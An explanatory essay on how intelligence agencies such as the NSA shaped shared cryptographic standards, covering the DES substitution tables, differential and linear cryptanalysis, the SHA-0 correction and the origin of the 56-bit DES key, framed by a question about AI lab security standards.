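# How intelligence agencies have weakened shared security standards, from the DES key to Dual_EC_DRBG, and what this means for AI lab security

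## How shared security standards are made and what a signals agency wants from them

A signals agency is a state body that intercepts and decrypts communications and usually also protects its own state's systems. The best known are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. A shared standard is a published specification that many parties adopt, for example one that defines an encryption method. Signals agencies employ many of the people who know most about encryption, so civilian standards bodies have asked them for help. Since the 1970s, outside scientists have argued about what the agencies did in that role. Most of the argument concerns two American standards, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became a federal standard in 1977, and Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random-number generator that entered a federal standard in 2006. The same question arises for any security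 standard that AI companies and governments might write together, especially if the governments are rivals.

### Ciphers, keys and random numbers

A cipher is a procedure, or algorithm, for turning readable text into scrambled text and back. The procedure can be public as long as the key stays secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), a staff report on the NSA's part in DES, defines the key as the string of binary numbers that directs the encryption.

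An eavesdropper who has the scrambled text but no key can try every possible key until one produces something readable. This is called brute-force search. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a machine that tries a billion a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key.

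However, key length sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength. The Senate staff noted that if the algorithm itself is weak, an attacker can use a shortcut to skip most of the search for the key. Key length is easy to check, but specialists may need years to find out whether a shortcut exists, and their failure to find one does not prove that nobody else has.

Keys also have to be hard for an attacker to guess, so software makes them from random numbers. As *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains, a computer usually collects a small amount of physical randomness from its unpredictable parts, removes the biases, and feeds the result to an algorithm that expands it into as many random numbers as the software needs. The algorithm is deterministic, so anyone who learns the starting value can compute everything that follows. A good generator's outputs must therefore reveal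 nothing about its internal state or its other outputs.

An ordinary visit to a bank's website uses all of this. The customer's browser and the bank's server use a protocol called TLS, which secures "https" addresses. Each side sends the other a new random number, unencrypted, to make the session unique. Each side also generates random numbers that it keeps secret, and the two sides use these to work out a key that an eavesdropper cannot compute. A cipher then uses the key to scramble the password and the account balance. If an eavesdropper can work backwards from a public random number to the state of the generator that produced it, they can predict the secret numbers that come next, work out the key, and read the whole session without attacking the cipher.

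### From designer to user

Some software developers quietly design their own random-number generators, which usually turn out to be unsafe once outsiders examine them. A developer could read the whole research literature and pick a design that has survived scrutiny, but Bernstein and colleagues observe that most don't have time for this and rely on standards organisations instead.

In the United States, the main body that sets these standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department that was called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) until 1988. According to NIST (2016), the agency identifies a need, announces the project and looks for existing solutions, sometimes through an open competition among cryptographers. It then publishes a draft, usually takes comments for 30 to 90 days, revises the text and issues it. The most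 formal product is a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS), which needs the approval of the Secretary of Commerce and binds federal agencies, except for their national security systems. DES was a FIPS. NIST puts other material, including its specifications for random-number generators, into less formal Special Publications. Nobody outside the federal government has to follow either kind, but many companies do.

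The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body, can adopt a standard from NIST. DES reached the financial industry this way, becoming an ANSI standard in 1981. ANSI also represents the United States at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose other members are the standards institutes of more than 160 countries. Standards don't always move between these bodies in the same order, and sometimes two bodies draft nearly the same text at the same time. A NIST standard can spread widely. For example, the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher that succeeded DES, is part of an ISO standard and is the preferred cipher for securing Wi-Fi, and software that follows version 1.2 of TLS must include it.

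Programmers then write the algorithm into a cryptographic library, a collection of ready-made code such as the open-source OpenSSL or Microsoft's SChannel. A vendor may send its product to a testing laboratory for FIPS validation, which certifies that the product meets the federal standards. Other programmers build the library into browsers, servers and payment systems, which a bank's customers use without having chosen the algorithm or the library.

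A bug in one company's program harms that company's customers, but a flaw in a specification affects every program that follows it, and the more carefully programmers follow it, the more exactly they reproduce the flaw. Validation does not catch the flaw, because the laboratory compares the product with the standard and the flawed product matches. One party cannot easily switch to another algorithm alone, because both ends of a connection must use the same one. Even after everyone agrees that an algorithm has to go, replacing it is expensive, slow and disruptive, as NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* acknowledged in 2025. Improvements to a specification also reach every program that follows it, so an expert who repairs a cipher before publication can protect millions of people.

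### The NSA's two jobs

In 2008 the NSA described its work as "two national missions": signals intelligence (collecting and reading foreign communications) and information assurance (protecting the systems on which US national security depends). The NSA's *Operating Under Legal Authorities* sets out a separate legal basis for each. Executive Order 12333, of December 1981, covers the collection of foreign intelligence. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-12, makes the agency the national manager for "national security systems", broadly the government systems that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence work.

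When each state built its own secret ciphers, an agency could make strong ciphers at home and break foreign ones with little conflict between the two jobs. With a shared standard, friends and targets use the same algorithm. If a foreign ministry buys American software, a weakness in the standard helps the NSA's codebreakers but also exposes American banks and government offices. According to NIST, the NSA has also approved a subset of NIST's algorithms for classified information up to Top Secret, so it has a strong reason to want at least those algorithms to be sound.

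None of these legal texts specifies which mission takes priority when the two conflict over a civilian standard. One apparent solution is agency-only access, through a weakness that the agency believes only it can exploit. Intelligence officials call this NOBUS, for "nobody but us". If the agency's belief is correct, codebreakers keep their access and everyone else stays safe.

### How the NSA came to advise the civilian standards body

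The Brooks Act of 1965 made NBS, a civilian agency, responsible for standards governing the federal government's purchase and use of computers. After studies that began in 1968, NBS concluded that the government needed a single encryption standard for its unclassified data. It had little expertise in encryption, so it asked the NSA to help judge candidate algorithms for the standard, which became DES.

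In 1984 a directive from President Reagan, NSDD-145, took responsibility for the security of US information systems away from NBS and gave it to the NSA's director. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's document collection *Computer Security Act of 1987* includes a memo in which Clinton Brooks, special assistant to the NSA's director, wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive. The memo is good evidence that the agency had sought the role.

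The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) again made NBS responsible for standards protecting sensitive but unclassified federal information. NBS was to do this "drawing on the technical advice and assistance" of the NSA "where appropriate", but was to decide for itself whether the NSA's guidelines suited civilian needs. Only the President could overrule a standard, and he had to notify Congress when he did. The Act also created an advisory board with at least one seat for the NSA.

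A year later the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together. Socolar (1989), testifying for Congress's auditors in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that it appeared to give the NSA more than the consultant's role Congress had in mind. The memorandum set up a working group of three people from each agency to review technical security methods before they were made public. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go to the President, with no action taken until it was resolved. NIST replied that the clause covered only proposed research projects and gave the group no power to approve standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay work NIST thought worthwhile. He acknowledged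 that NIST might keep firm control in practice, regardless of the wording, so his testimony is evidence that the NSA had an opening for influence, but not that it used it.

The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* section, which Congress has amended several times since 2002, now requires NIST to consult the NSA and several other bodies when it writes security standards. The consultation is meant to avoid duplicated effort and keep civilian standards compatible with those for national security systems. The section also requires an opportunity for public comment. The current Code still gives the NSA a seat on the advisory board. By 2016, technical staff from the two agencies were meeting monthly, and NSA employees could co-author NIST publications or submit their own algorithms. That year, NIST conceded a "possibility for tension" between its mission to spread strong cryptography and the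 law enforcement and national security missions of other agencies, but said it makes its decisions independently.

### Britain, Russia and China

In Britain, GCHQ does both jobs. Its intelligence and security missions go back to the end of the First World War, and Parliament put both into law in the Intelligence Services Act 1994 (Ensor, 2014, *GCHQ, the National Technical Authority for Information Assurance*). The security side advised government on cryptographic standards but had lower standing. In *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019), former GCHQ director Hannigan recalls that many staff considered the security role secondary and unglamorous and saw a posting there as a step backwards or downwards, though he adds that his predecessors did a good deal to change that. When ministers wanted a public-facing National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), they put it inside GCHQ because the expertise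 and the secret data were already there. The NCSC's chief executive reports to GCHQ's director, and in 2026 the NCSC still described itself as a part of GCHQ.

Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) both designs ciphers and breaks them. Until 2003, a single agency, FAPSI, handled both signals intelligence and the security of government communications. When FAPSI was dissolved, its interception branch went to the FSB and became Centre 16, which intercepts and decrypts messages and breaks into foreign networks, according to the British government's factsheet *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023). *GOST R 34.12-2015* (Dolmatov, 2016) records that a different FSB centre developed Kuznyechik, a cipher in Russia's national standard.

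China regulates encryption according to the kind of information it protects. The State Cryptography Administration strictly regulates the encryption that guards state secrets, as Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Encryption Law* explains. Companies and individuals use "commercial" encryption. For this category, China Daily's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) provides mandatory national standards, voluntary standards, and a state-backed system of testing and certification. The main regulator of commercial encryption is the Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). The law covers protection but not interception, so it does not show how close the Chinese bodies that set standards are to those that collect intelligence.

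### Four ways to weaken a standard

An agency that wants a shared standard to be weaker than it could be has four broad options, which leave very different evidence.

A signals agency can press for a visible limit on a standard's strength, most simply a short key. The classic case is the 56-bit key of DES. Anyone can read the limit in the specification and estimate what an attack would cost, and a worried user can look for something stronger. Any other government with the money for a large enough machine can also carry out the attack.

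A standard can look sound but contain a hidden weakness that only someone with secret knowledge can exploit. Cryptographers call such a weakness a backdoor when it is deliberate. A backdoor can be placed in the fixed numbers that an algorithm uses, since whoever chose them may hold a matching secret. Dual EC is accused of containing a backdoor of this kind. This method suits an agency that wants exclusive access better than the other methods do. It is also difficult to prove from the specification alone, because the published numbers look the same whether their author kept the secret or discarded it.

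Some standards contain several algorithms and let the implementer choose. An agency then needs only one of them to be weak. A weak option harms only those who use it, so it is easier to defend in committee, but the agency must then persuade suppliers to select it. The two methods can be combined, as with Dual EC, which was one of four generators in its NIST standard. Bernstein and colleagues infer a plan to pay developers to include it "at least as an option but preferably as default".

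An agency that discovers an attack on a standard can keep it secret and let people go on using the standard unchanged. The American and British governments both openly withhold some of the flaws they find in technology. In November 2017 the United States published its procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose, and Britain followed a year later, as SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* reported. "We do not disclose every vulnerability we find," Britain's NCSC wrote at the time. These statements do not show that either government has kept quiet about a flaw in a standard it helped to write. Designers can also strengthen a cipher against an attack while keeping the attack itself secret, as happened with the substitution tables inside DES.

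People who know this history draw three different conclusions from it. Some hold that signals agencies strengthen shared standards, because the agencies know of attacks that nobody else has found and their own countries rely on those standards. Others accept that an agency may keep some access for itself, as long as the standard protects its users from everyone else. Still others regard an agency that helps write a standard as an attacker, and would treat its contributions as they would an enemy's.

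## The view that agencies strengthen standards: the DES substitution tables

People who think signals agencies strengthen shared standards say an agency that breaks ciphers every day knows of attacks that banks and the civilian body writing the standard don't. It can therefore test a cipher for weaknesses they would miss and repair the design before publication, even if it must keep the reason secret.

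Dickie George, then technical director of the NSA's information assurance directorate, made this case for DES at a security conference in 2011. He had served on one of the teams that evaluated the cipher in the 1970s and had spent a year piecing together the agency's part from old documents and notes. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), he said the NSA wanted to make sure that no attack on the cipher beat brute-force search and to change nothing that didn't need changing. The agency decided early on not to submit its own cipher because it expected people would not trust one. It found one thing to fix in IBM's design, the substitution tables (S-boxes). American government offices and banks would rely on DES, George said, so "it had to be as good as advertised."

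George was defending his employer, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But the tables are public, and since 1990 outsiders have known enough to measure how good they are.

### How DES works

DES encrypts text in blocks of 64 bits under a 56-bit key. Its basic operation is exclusive or (XOR), which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes the steps. Coppersmith was on the IBM team and helped design the substitution tables.

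1. DES reorders the 64 bits in a fixed way and splits them into two halves of 32 bits.
2. A scrambling function takes one half, together with 48 bits selected from the key, and produces 32 new bits.
3. DES XORs those 32 bits into the other half, and the halves change places.
4. DES repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed 16 rounds, with a different selection of key bits each time, and then reverses the reordering of step 1.

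The scrambling function expands its 32 bits to 48 by copying half of them, and XORs the result with the 48 key bits. It then splits the 48 bits into eight groups of six and looks up each group in its own table, which has four rows and 16 columns. The outer two bits of the group select the row, the inner four select the column, and the entry there is a four-bit number from 0 to 15. The eight tables produce 32 bits in total, and a fixed permutation rearranges them so that each table's output reaches several different tables in the next round.

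Apart from the table lookups, every step in DES either moves bits around or XORs them, and both operations are linear. If the tables were linear too, the whole cipher would reduce to simultaneous linear equations, and an attacker with a few plaintexts and their matching ciphertexts could solve them for the key. Whether DES can be broken faster than by brute-force search therefore depends heavily on its eight tables of 64 entries each.

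### Differential cryptanalysis on one table

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, worked on differential cryptanalysis from 1988 and began publishing it in 1990. Their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) gives the full account. Differential cryptanalysis is mainly a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker has to get the target machine to encrypt texts the attacker has chosen. The attacker submits these texts in pairs that differ in a fixed set of bits.

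Without the key, an attacker can't follow a single text through the cipher, because unknown key bits alter it in every round. The difference between two texts is easier to follow. If two inputs *a* and *b* meet the same key bits *k*, then (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*, where ⊕ stands for XOR, so the key cancels out. The stretching and shuffling steps carry a difference to places that the attacker can work out in advance. Only the tables make its path uncertain, and for a given input difference they produce some output differences more often than others.

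Take the first table and the input difference 110100. The 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs with this difference, one of which is 000100 and 110000. Counting rows and columns from zero, the first input selects row 0 and column 2, where the table has 13 (1101 in binary). The second selects row 2 and column 8, where it has 15 (1111). The two outputs differ by 0010. The same sum for all 32 pairs gives these counts:

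| Output difference | Pairs out of 32 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0010 | 8 | 25% |
| 0111 | 6 | 19% |
| 0001 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 1101 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 0011 | 3 | 9% |
| 1000 | 3 | 9% |
| 1111 | 3 | 9% |
| 0100 | 1 | 3% |
| The other eight | 0 | 0% |

A perfectly even table would have two pairs for each of the 16 output differences. In this table, half of the differences never occur and one occurs a quarter of the time.

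This unevenness reveals key bits. In Biham and Shamir's example, the two groups of six bits are 000001 and 110101 before they are combined with the key bits, and the outputs differ by 1101. Only four pairs of inputs with the same difference produce that output difference, so only eight of the 64 possible values of the six key bits fit. A second pair of texts allows six values, only two of which are among the first eight. A pair with another input difference can then separate the last two.

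For this, the attacker has to know the input and output of the tables in the final round. Half of the encrypted text reveals the input. The output difference depends on the earlier rounds, so the attacker has to predict how the difference changes in each of them, and the probabilities of these predictions multiply. For example, the input difference 001100 produces the output difference 1110 in the first table for 7 of 32 pairs. Biham and Shamir use this to build a three-round pattern. The difference changes as predicted with probability 7/32 in the first round, doesn't enter the tables in the second, and changes as predicted with probability 7/32 again in the third. The whole pattern holds with probability (7/32)², or about 5%.

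Attacking sixteen rounds requires a pattern whose probability falls more slowly from round to round. The best one they found sends a difference into three neighbouring tables at once and needs all three to give the same output for both texts. The probabilities for the three tables are 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. If all three outputs match, no difference enters the tables in the next round, so the probability falls only every second round. Over 13 rounds the pattern holds with probability (1/234)⁶, or about 1 in 2⁴⁷.

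### The design rules that block the attack

IBM did not publish its reasons for choosing the tables. Coppersmith published the reasons twenty years later, listing eight criteria for the tables and three for the permutation that follows them.

| Criterion | Requirement | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Six bits in, four bits out | Sets the largest size that let DES fit on one chip in 1974 |
| S-2 | No single output bit is close to a linear function of the input bits | Keeps the cipher away from solvable equations |
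| S-3 | With the outer two input bits fixed, each output occurs exactly once | Stops a difference in the inner four bits from vanishing |
| S-4 | Inputs that differ in one bit give outputs that differ in at least two | Spreads a difference to more tables |
| S-5 | The same holds for inputs that differ in exactly the two middle bits | Spreads a difference to more tables |
| S-6 | An input difference of the form 11xy00 never gives equal outputs | Stops a difference from vanishing across two neighbouring tables |
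| S-7 | At most 8 of the 32 pairs with any input difference share an output difference | Caps the attacker's probability at 1/4 per table |
| S-8 | A tighter limit applies to equal outputs across three neighbouring tables | Weakens the attacker's best pattern |
| P-1 to P-3 | Each table's output bits reach six different tables in the next round, and two tables never feed each other's middle bits | Rules out patterns that use one table per round |

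All the criteria except S-1 and S-2 work against differential cryptanalysis. An attacker wants a difference between two inputs to enter as few tables as possible and leave their outputs unchanged. Each table shares its first two and last two input bits with its neighbours, so a difference that enters only one table must lie in its middle two bits. S-3 guarantees that such a difference changes the table's output, and S-4 and S-5 guarantee that it changes at least two output bits, which the permutation sends to different tables.

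A difference cannot vanish in just two neighbouring tables either. Under S-3, it could vanish in both only if it reached the outer bits on the side where the tables meet. The second table's input difference would then have the form 11xy00, and under S-6 a difference of that form never vanishes. Three tables are therefore the fewest in which a difference can vanish, and Biham and Shamir used this three-table pattern.

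The IBM team had anticipated this pattern and wrote S-8 to make it as improbable as possible. If the three tables had met only the general cap in S-7, the pattern's probability could have been as high as (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, instead of 1 in 234. Over 13 rounds, that would have made the attack about 2,000 times easier. Coppersmith calculates that in all other patterns, a difference enters at least 1.6 tables per round on average, and each of those tables reduces the pattern's probability by a factor of four or more.

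### What happens to DES with other tables

The plain version of the attack does worse than brute-force search against full DES. Biham and Shamir estimate that it needs 2⁵⁸ chosen texts, while brute-force search takes at most 2⁵⁵ trials once the attacker exploits a symmetry in the cipher. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (1993) reduces the requirement to 2⁴⁷ chosen texts by grouping them so that the first round adds nothing to the number needed. The attacker discards more than 99.9% of these texts and finds the key from the rest in about 2³⁷ steps. This was the first published attack on the full cipher that beat brute-force search. An attacker who can only overhear texts, not choose them, needs about 2⁵⁵ of them, which is no improvement on brute force.

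In practice, 2⁴⁷ texts is about a petabyte of data. Coppersmith objects to comparing that number with the number of keys, because an attacker can try keys on as many of their own machines as they can afford, but only the target machine holds the secret key and can encrypt the chosen texts. At a million blocks a second, that machine would need more than four years to encrypt them all.

Biham and Shamir then altered the cipher and attacked it again, which gives the best measure of what the tables were worth.

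| Version of 16-round DES | Chosen texts needed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| The same eight tables in a worse order | 2³⁸ (270 billion) |
| One entry changed in one table | 2³³ (9 billion) |
| Tables with perfectly even difference counts | 2²⁶ (67 million) |
| Completely random tables | 2²¹ (2 million) |
| Tables whose rows are random orderings of 0 to 15 | 2⁴⁴ to 2⁴⁸ |

With random tables, the attack needs 16 megabytes of chosen text. Some of the critics wanted random tables. NBS held a workshop on the draft standard in September 1976, and *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) recorded the discussion. A Bell Labs participant named Sloan had noticed structure in the tables, distrusted it, and recommended random ones. Another participant, Kahn, asked why IBM hadn't picked the tables "out of a hat". Walter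 Tuchman of IBM replied that its method produced a stronger algorithm. Sloan's colleague Morris agreed that well-designed tables had to be better than random ones. Someone also proposed XORing together three sets of tables, from IBM, NBS and an engineers' association, so that nobody would have to trust a single author. That would almost certainly have destroyed the rule in S-3, and with it most of the protection.

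The critics were competent, and their suspicion was reasonable given what they knew. They could not have known that their remedy would make the cipher about 67 million times easier to attack by a method none of them had heard of. Even after Biham and Shamir published the method, several researchers proposed fixing the tables by making their difference counts perfectly even, and the resulting tables turned out to be far weaker than the originals. This is very good evidence for the first half of the view, that people with secret knowledge can protect users who cannot check their advice.

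The last row of the table suggests that this took only limited secret knowledge, though. If every row of every substitution table contains the numbers 0 to 15 in random order, the attack needs between about an eighth as much data as against real DES and roughly the same amount. Most of the advantage over random tables therefore comes from one simple rule, S-3, and the other criteria added a modest margin. Anyone could read S-3 off the published tables, but outsiders in 1976 had no way to tell that it mattered.

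### IBM or the NSA?

The tables were strong, but it is less clear that the NSA made them so. Coppersmith writes that the IBM team knew differential cryptanalysis well by 1974, under the name "T attack", and he credits the NSA only with "technical advice". Tuchman gave a similar account at the 1976 workshop. He said that IBM had worked out its criteria independently and discovered only when it applied for export approval that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", which the NSA then asked it not to reveal. He also said that the algorithm in the published draft was "precisely what IBM submitted" and that IBM alone was responsible for it.

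George gave a different account in 2011, saying, "We had to change the S-boxes." According to the abstract of his talk, *NSA's Role in the Development of DES* (George, 2011), the NSA worked with IBM to modify an algorithm that IBM had already submitted.

The two sides don't really conflict over who knew first. If IBM's principles matched ones that were already classified, somebody in the government had them before IBM did, and the NSA is the obvious candidate. Nobody has reliably established when. In a mailing-list post, *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Farquhar (2008) passed on an Australian intelligence officer's recollection that a well-known cryptographer had said the NSA knew of the method by about 1965. Farquhar looked for the original statement and never found it, so this date is hearsay.

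The conflict over who made the tables is harder to resolve. Both men may be describing the same events from different sides. The NSA had given Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him while IBM was still revising its design, so the version IBM submitted could have included the agency's changes, although that doesn't fit well with George's abstract. Hughes (2004), who had interviewed Tuchman, offers another possibility in *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*. As Hughes retells it, the process began with a set of mathematical requirements. An IBM mainframe ran over a weekend and printed candidate tables that met them, and the chip designers picked the set that needed the smallest chip. The NSA had no part in the choice "after the requirements were set", but Hughes doesn't report who set them. The Senate staff's 1978 summary concluded that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" in developing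 the structure of the tables, which would fit an agency that advised on the requirements and left the rest to IBM.

We would need the tables from before and after the NSA saw them to settle the matter. Without them, DES supports only a weaker claim than George's. The NSA had the opportunity and knowledge to weaken the tables, but it let through a set that resisted an attack it very probably knew about. This is good evidence that the NSA didn't sabotage the tables, but it doesn't prove that the agency's help was necessary, because IBM says it had found both the attack and the defence by itself.

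### The attack that the tables did not stop

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui presented a different attack, linear cryptanalysis. The attacker looks for an XOR of a table's input bits that equals an XOR of its output bits more or less often than half the time. The attacker can chain these imbalances through the rounds to find a slight statistical bias in the whole cipher, and with enough texts can use that bias to recover key bits.

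Criterion S-2 only partly addresses this danger because it considers output bits one at a time. In the fifth DES table, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, compared with about 32 in a well-balanced table. Coppersmith describes a stronger criterion, S-2′, that would have covered combinations of output bits, but says that to the best of his recollection it was not among the design rules. He adds that S-2 still helped DES resist attack.

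Matsui's *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (1994) broke the full cipher with 2⁴⁷ known texts, which an eavesdropper can collect without choosing them. He soon reduced this to 2⁴³ and used the improved attack to recover a key in fifty days on twelve computers. Differential cryptanalysis needs about 4,000 times as many known texts. Junod's *On the Complexity of Matsui's Attack* (2001) still ranked linear cryptanalysis as the most powerful attack on DES. Biham and Biryukov's *An Improvement of Davies' Attack on DES* added a third method that beats brute-force search, with about 2⁵⁰ texts and 2⁵⁰ steps. It exploits a correlation between neighbouring tables, and the paper suggests further rules that would have prevented it.

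So the tables were hardened very carefully against one attack and less carefully against two others. Either the NSA did not know about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it knew and did not mention it. The cryptographer Steven Bellovin, in a message that Hughes was answering, wrote that "they did not know" about it and cited Coppersmith's article. But the article reports only what was missing from IBM's list, not what the NSA knew. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known of, he refused to answer.

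There are reasons to think the agency did not know of linear cryptanalysis. George said that the agency wanted a cipher on which no attack beat brute-force search. The plain differential attack needs 2⁵⁸ texts and so narrowly fails to beat it, which suggests that the designers had calculated how much work that attack would take. Linear cryptanalysis comfortably beats brute force, and a designer who knew of it could have added S-2′ to the list of criteria. It would also have been of little use to an agency that wanted to keep a private way in, because it takes about 70 terabytes of matching text under a single key, and the short key offered a much simpler route. Still, this is inference from motive, and no public document settles the question.

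None of the three attacks ended the use of DES. About 25 years after DES was developed, *A Chosen-Plaintext Linear Attack on DES* still described exhaustive key search as the most realistic way to break it, because the other attacks all need so much text.

### The correction to SHA

The NSA's other well-known repair was to a hash function, an algorithm that turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signature software signs this fingerprint rather than the whole document. If a forger can find two messages with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In 1993 NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the NSA had designed. It produces 160-bit fingerprints, so a forger who tries messages at random needs about 2⁸⁰ attempts to find a collision.

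The NSA soon found a flaw in it, and in 1995 NIST issued a corrected version, SHA-1. The original is now called SHA-0. The agencies did not explain the flaw. SHA-0 begins by expanding each message block from 16 32-bit words to 80, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. SHA-1 only adds a one-bit rotation of each new word. Without the rotation, the 32 bit positions in a word never mix during the expansion, so an attacker can plan a difference in one position without disturbing the other 31.

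Three years later the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that finds collisions in SHA-0 in about 2⁶¹ steps. The attack did not work on SHA-1 because of the one-bit rotation the NSA had added. Joux and colleagues produced an actual collision in SHA-0 in 2004. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a theoretical weakness in SHA-1 too. Researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first actual SHA-1 collision in 2017, 13 years after the one in SHA-0, using about 2⁶³ steps.

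This case is clearer than DES in one respect, because nobody disputes that the correction came from the NSA, and it came before outsiders had published any attack. But the agency was fixing its own mistake, which its own review had missed. It also gave up little by doing so, since a collision helps with forging signatures but is almost useless for reading intercepted messages.

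## The view that an agency may keep a margin of access: the 56-bit DES key

While the NSA was checking that the DES substitution tables were strong, it was also asking IBM for a shorter key. These actions are consistent for people who would let an agency keep some access to a shared standard as long as the standard keeps everyone else out. A sound cipher with a fairly short key seems to meet both conditions, because searching through the keys costs more than criminals, companies and most governments can afford.

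Supporters can add that in the 1970s the alternative was usually no encryption. At the September 1976 workshop that Branstad and colleagues recorded, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman pointed out that an important communications link between New York and Washington would use a special NSA algorithm instead of DES. He took this as a sign that DES wasn't good enough. Ruth Davis, who ran the NBS computing institute, replied that DES would protect areas that had never had protection.

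### "Nobody but us"

This reasoning is an example of NOBUS. In a Hoover Institution paper, Buchanan describes NOBUS as the American approach over several decades to the conflict between stealing secrets and protecting them.

Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that when the agency knows of a weakness, it asks who else could exploit it. If an attacker would still need "four acres of Cray computers in the basement", the agency may decide that nobody else can. In that case, Hayden said, it has no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed and may use it. He was talking about weaknesses the agency finds, and asking for one to be built in goes further. But his example of a weakness that takes enormous computing power to exploit fits a 56-bit key very well.

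Officials have also said openly why they want such access. In 1979, in the first public speech by a serving NSA director, Admiral Bobby Inman said the agency "would not continue to be in the signals intelligence business" if it didn't break a cipher at least occasionally.

Hayden added a condition in 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published NSA hacking tools. Truthdig's *Former NSA Director* reported that he said he could not defend an agency that has powerful tools and fails to keep them in its own hands. A short key does well by this standard because it involves no secret that a spy could steal, and only the cost of searching through the possible keys keeps other people out.

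### How the key became 56 bits

A DES key is 64 bits long, but eight of them are used only to check for errors, so an attacker has to guess only the other 56. Some of the people who have explained the choice of a 56-bit key had much more access to the facts than others.

In late 1977, after critics alleged that the NSA had forced IBM to weaken DES by shortening its key, the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence began an investigation. They interviewed people from the NSA, NBS, IBM and several other bodies, and analysed more than 200 pages of documents. They concluded that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", that IBM agreed the new size was more than adequate for commercial use, and that the NSA had not tampered with the design. The staff could read classified papers and question the people involved within a few years of the events, but they published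 only a short summary. It omits the original key length, the length the NSA asked for, and the agency's reason for wanting fewer bits.

All three are in the NSA's own history of the period, which Thomas R. Johnson wrote for readers with Top Secret clearance and the agency later declassified in part. According to Johnson, the NSA was divided over whether to help NBS. Its codebreakers worried that a good public cipher would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. The argument for helping was that the agency had recently discovered the Soviet Union was intercepting American government and defence-industry telephone calls on a large scale, which suggested that protecting American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones.

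The second argument won, and the agency turned to limiting the damage. Johnson describes two ideas for doing this. A single influential standard might drive out competing ciphers, leaving the NSA fewer to worry about. The standard might also withstand everything except a massive brute-force attack while being "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by very expensive means. The NSA therefore worked with IBM to strengthen the algorithm against every attack except brute force. It also tried to persuade the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, but they compromised on 56.

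Johnson had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing request in a document meant for colleagues. But he was writing about twenty years later, and in his notes for this passage he mainly cites a 1996 article in an internal NSA journal. He is also imprecise about some details. For example, he says the critics priced a search machine at about $9 million, less than half of Hellman's figure.

Tuchman, who led IBM's design team, knew firsthand what the NSA had asked for. At the 1976 workshop, Hellman said, without naming his source, that he had information that the NSA had set the key size. Tuchman answered that IBM alone was responsible for the algorithm and that there was "no collusion". But IBM was about to sell products based on the algorithm, and Tuchman's denial is compatible with Johnson's account, since IBM could have settled on 56 bits at the NSA's urging before it submitted the cipher.

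*The Data Encryption Standard*, an appendix to a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives a fourth account. It states that IBM shortened the key on the NSA's advice, but compares DES with Lucifer, an earlier IBM cipher with a 128-bit key. Johnson's figure of 64 bits probably refers to the revised version of Lucifer that Tuchman was working on when the NSA brought him in.

The evidence that the NSA pressed for a shorter key is strong, since it comes from both a congressional inquiry and the agency's own historian, Johnson. Only Johnson reports the request for 48 bits and the motive. Neither account shows that the agency built a machine to search DES keys.

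### What eight bits are worth

Hellman and his Stanford colleague Whitfield Diffie had described such a machine before DES became a standard. In October 1975 Hellman wrote to NBS that the cipher was "probably secure against commercial assault" but might be extremely vulnerable to an intelligence organisation. *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988), a history by NBS staff members Smid and Branstad, quotes the letter and summarises the machine's design. A million chips would work in parallel, each trying a million keys a second, and the machine would cost $20 million.

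Together, the chips would try 10¹² keys a second. The time for a full search is the number of possible keys divided by that speed. On average, they would find the right key halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 10¹² keys a second | Price of a machine that needs 20 hours, on the Stanford estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 minutes | $78,000 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours | $20 million |
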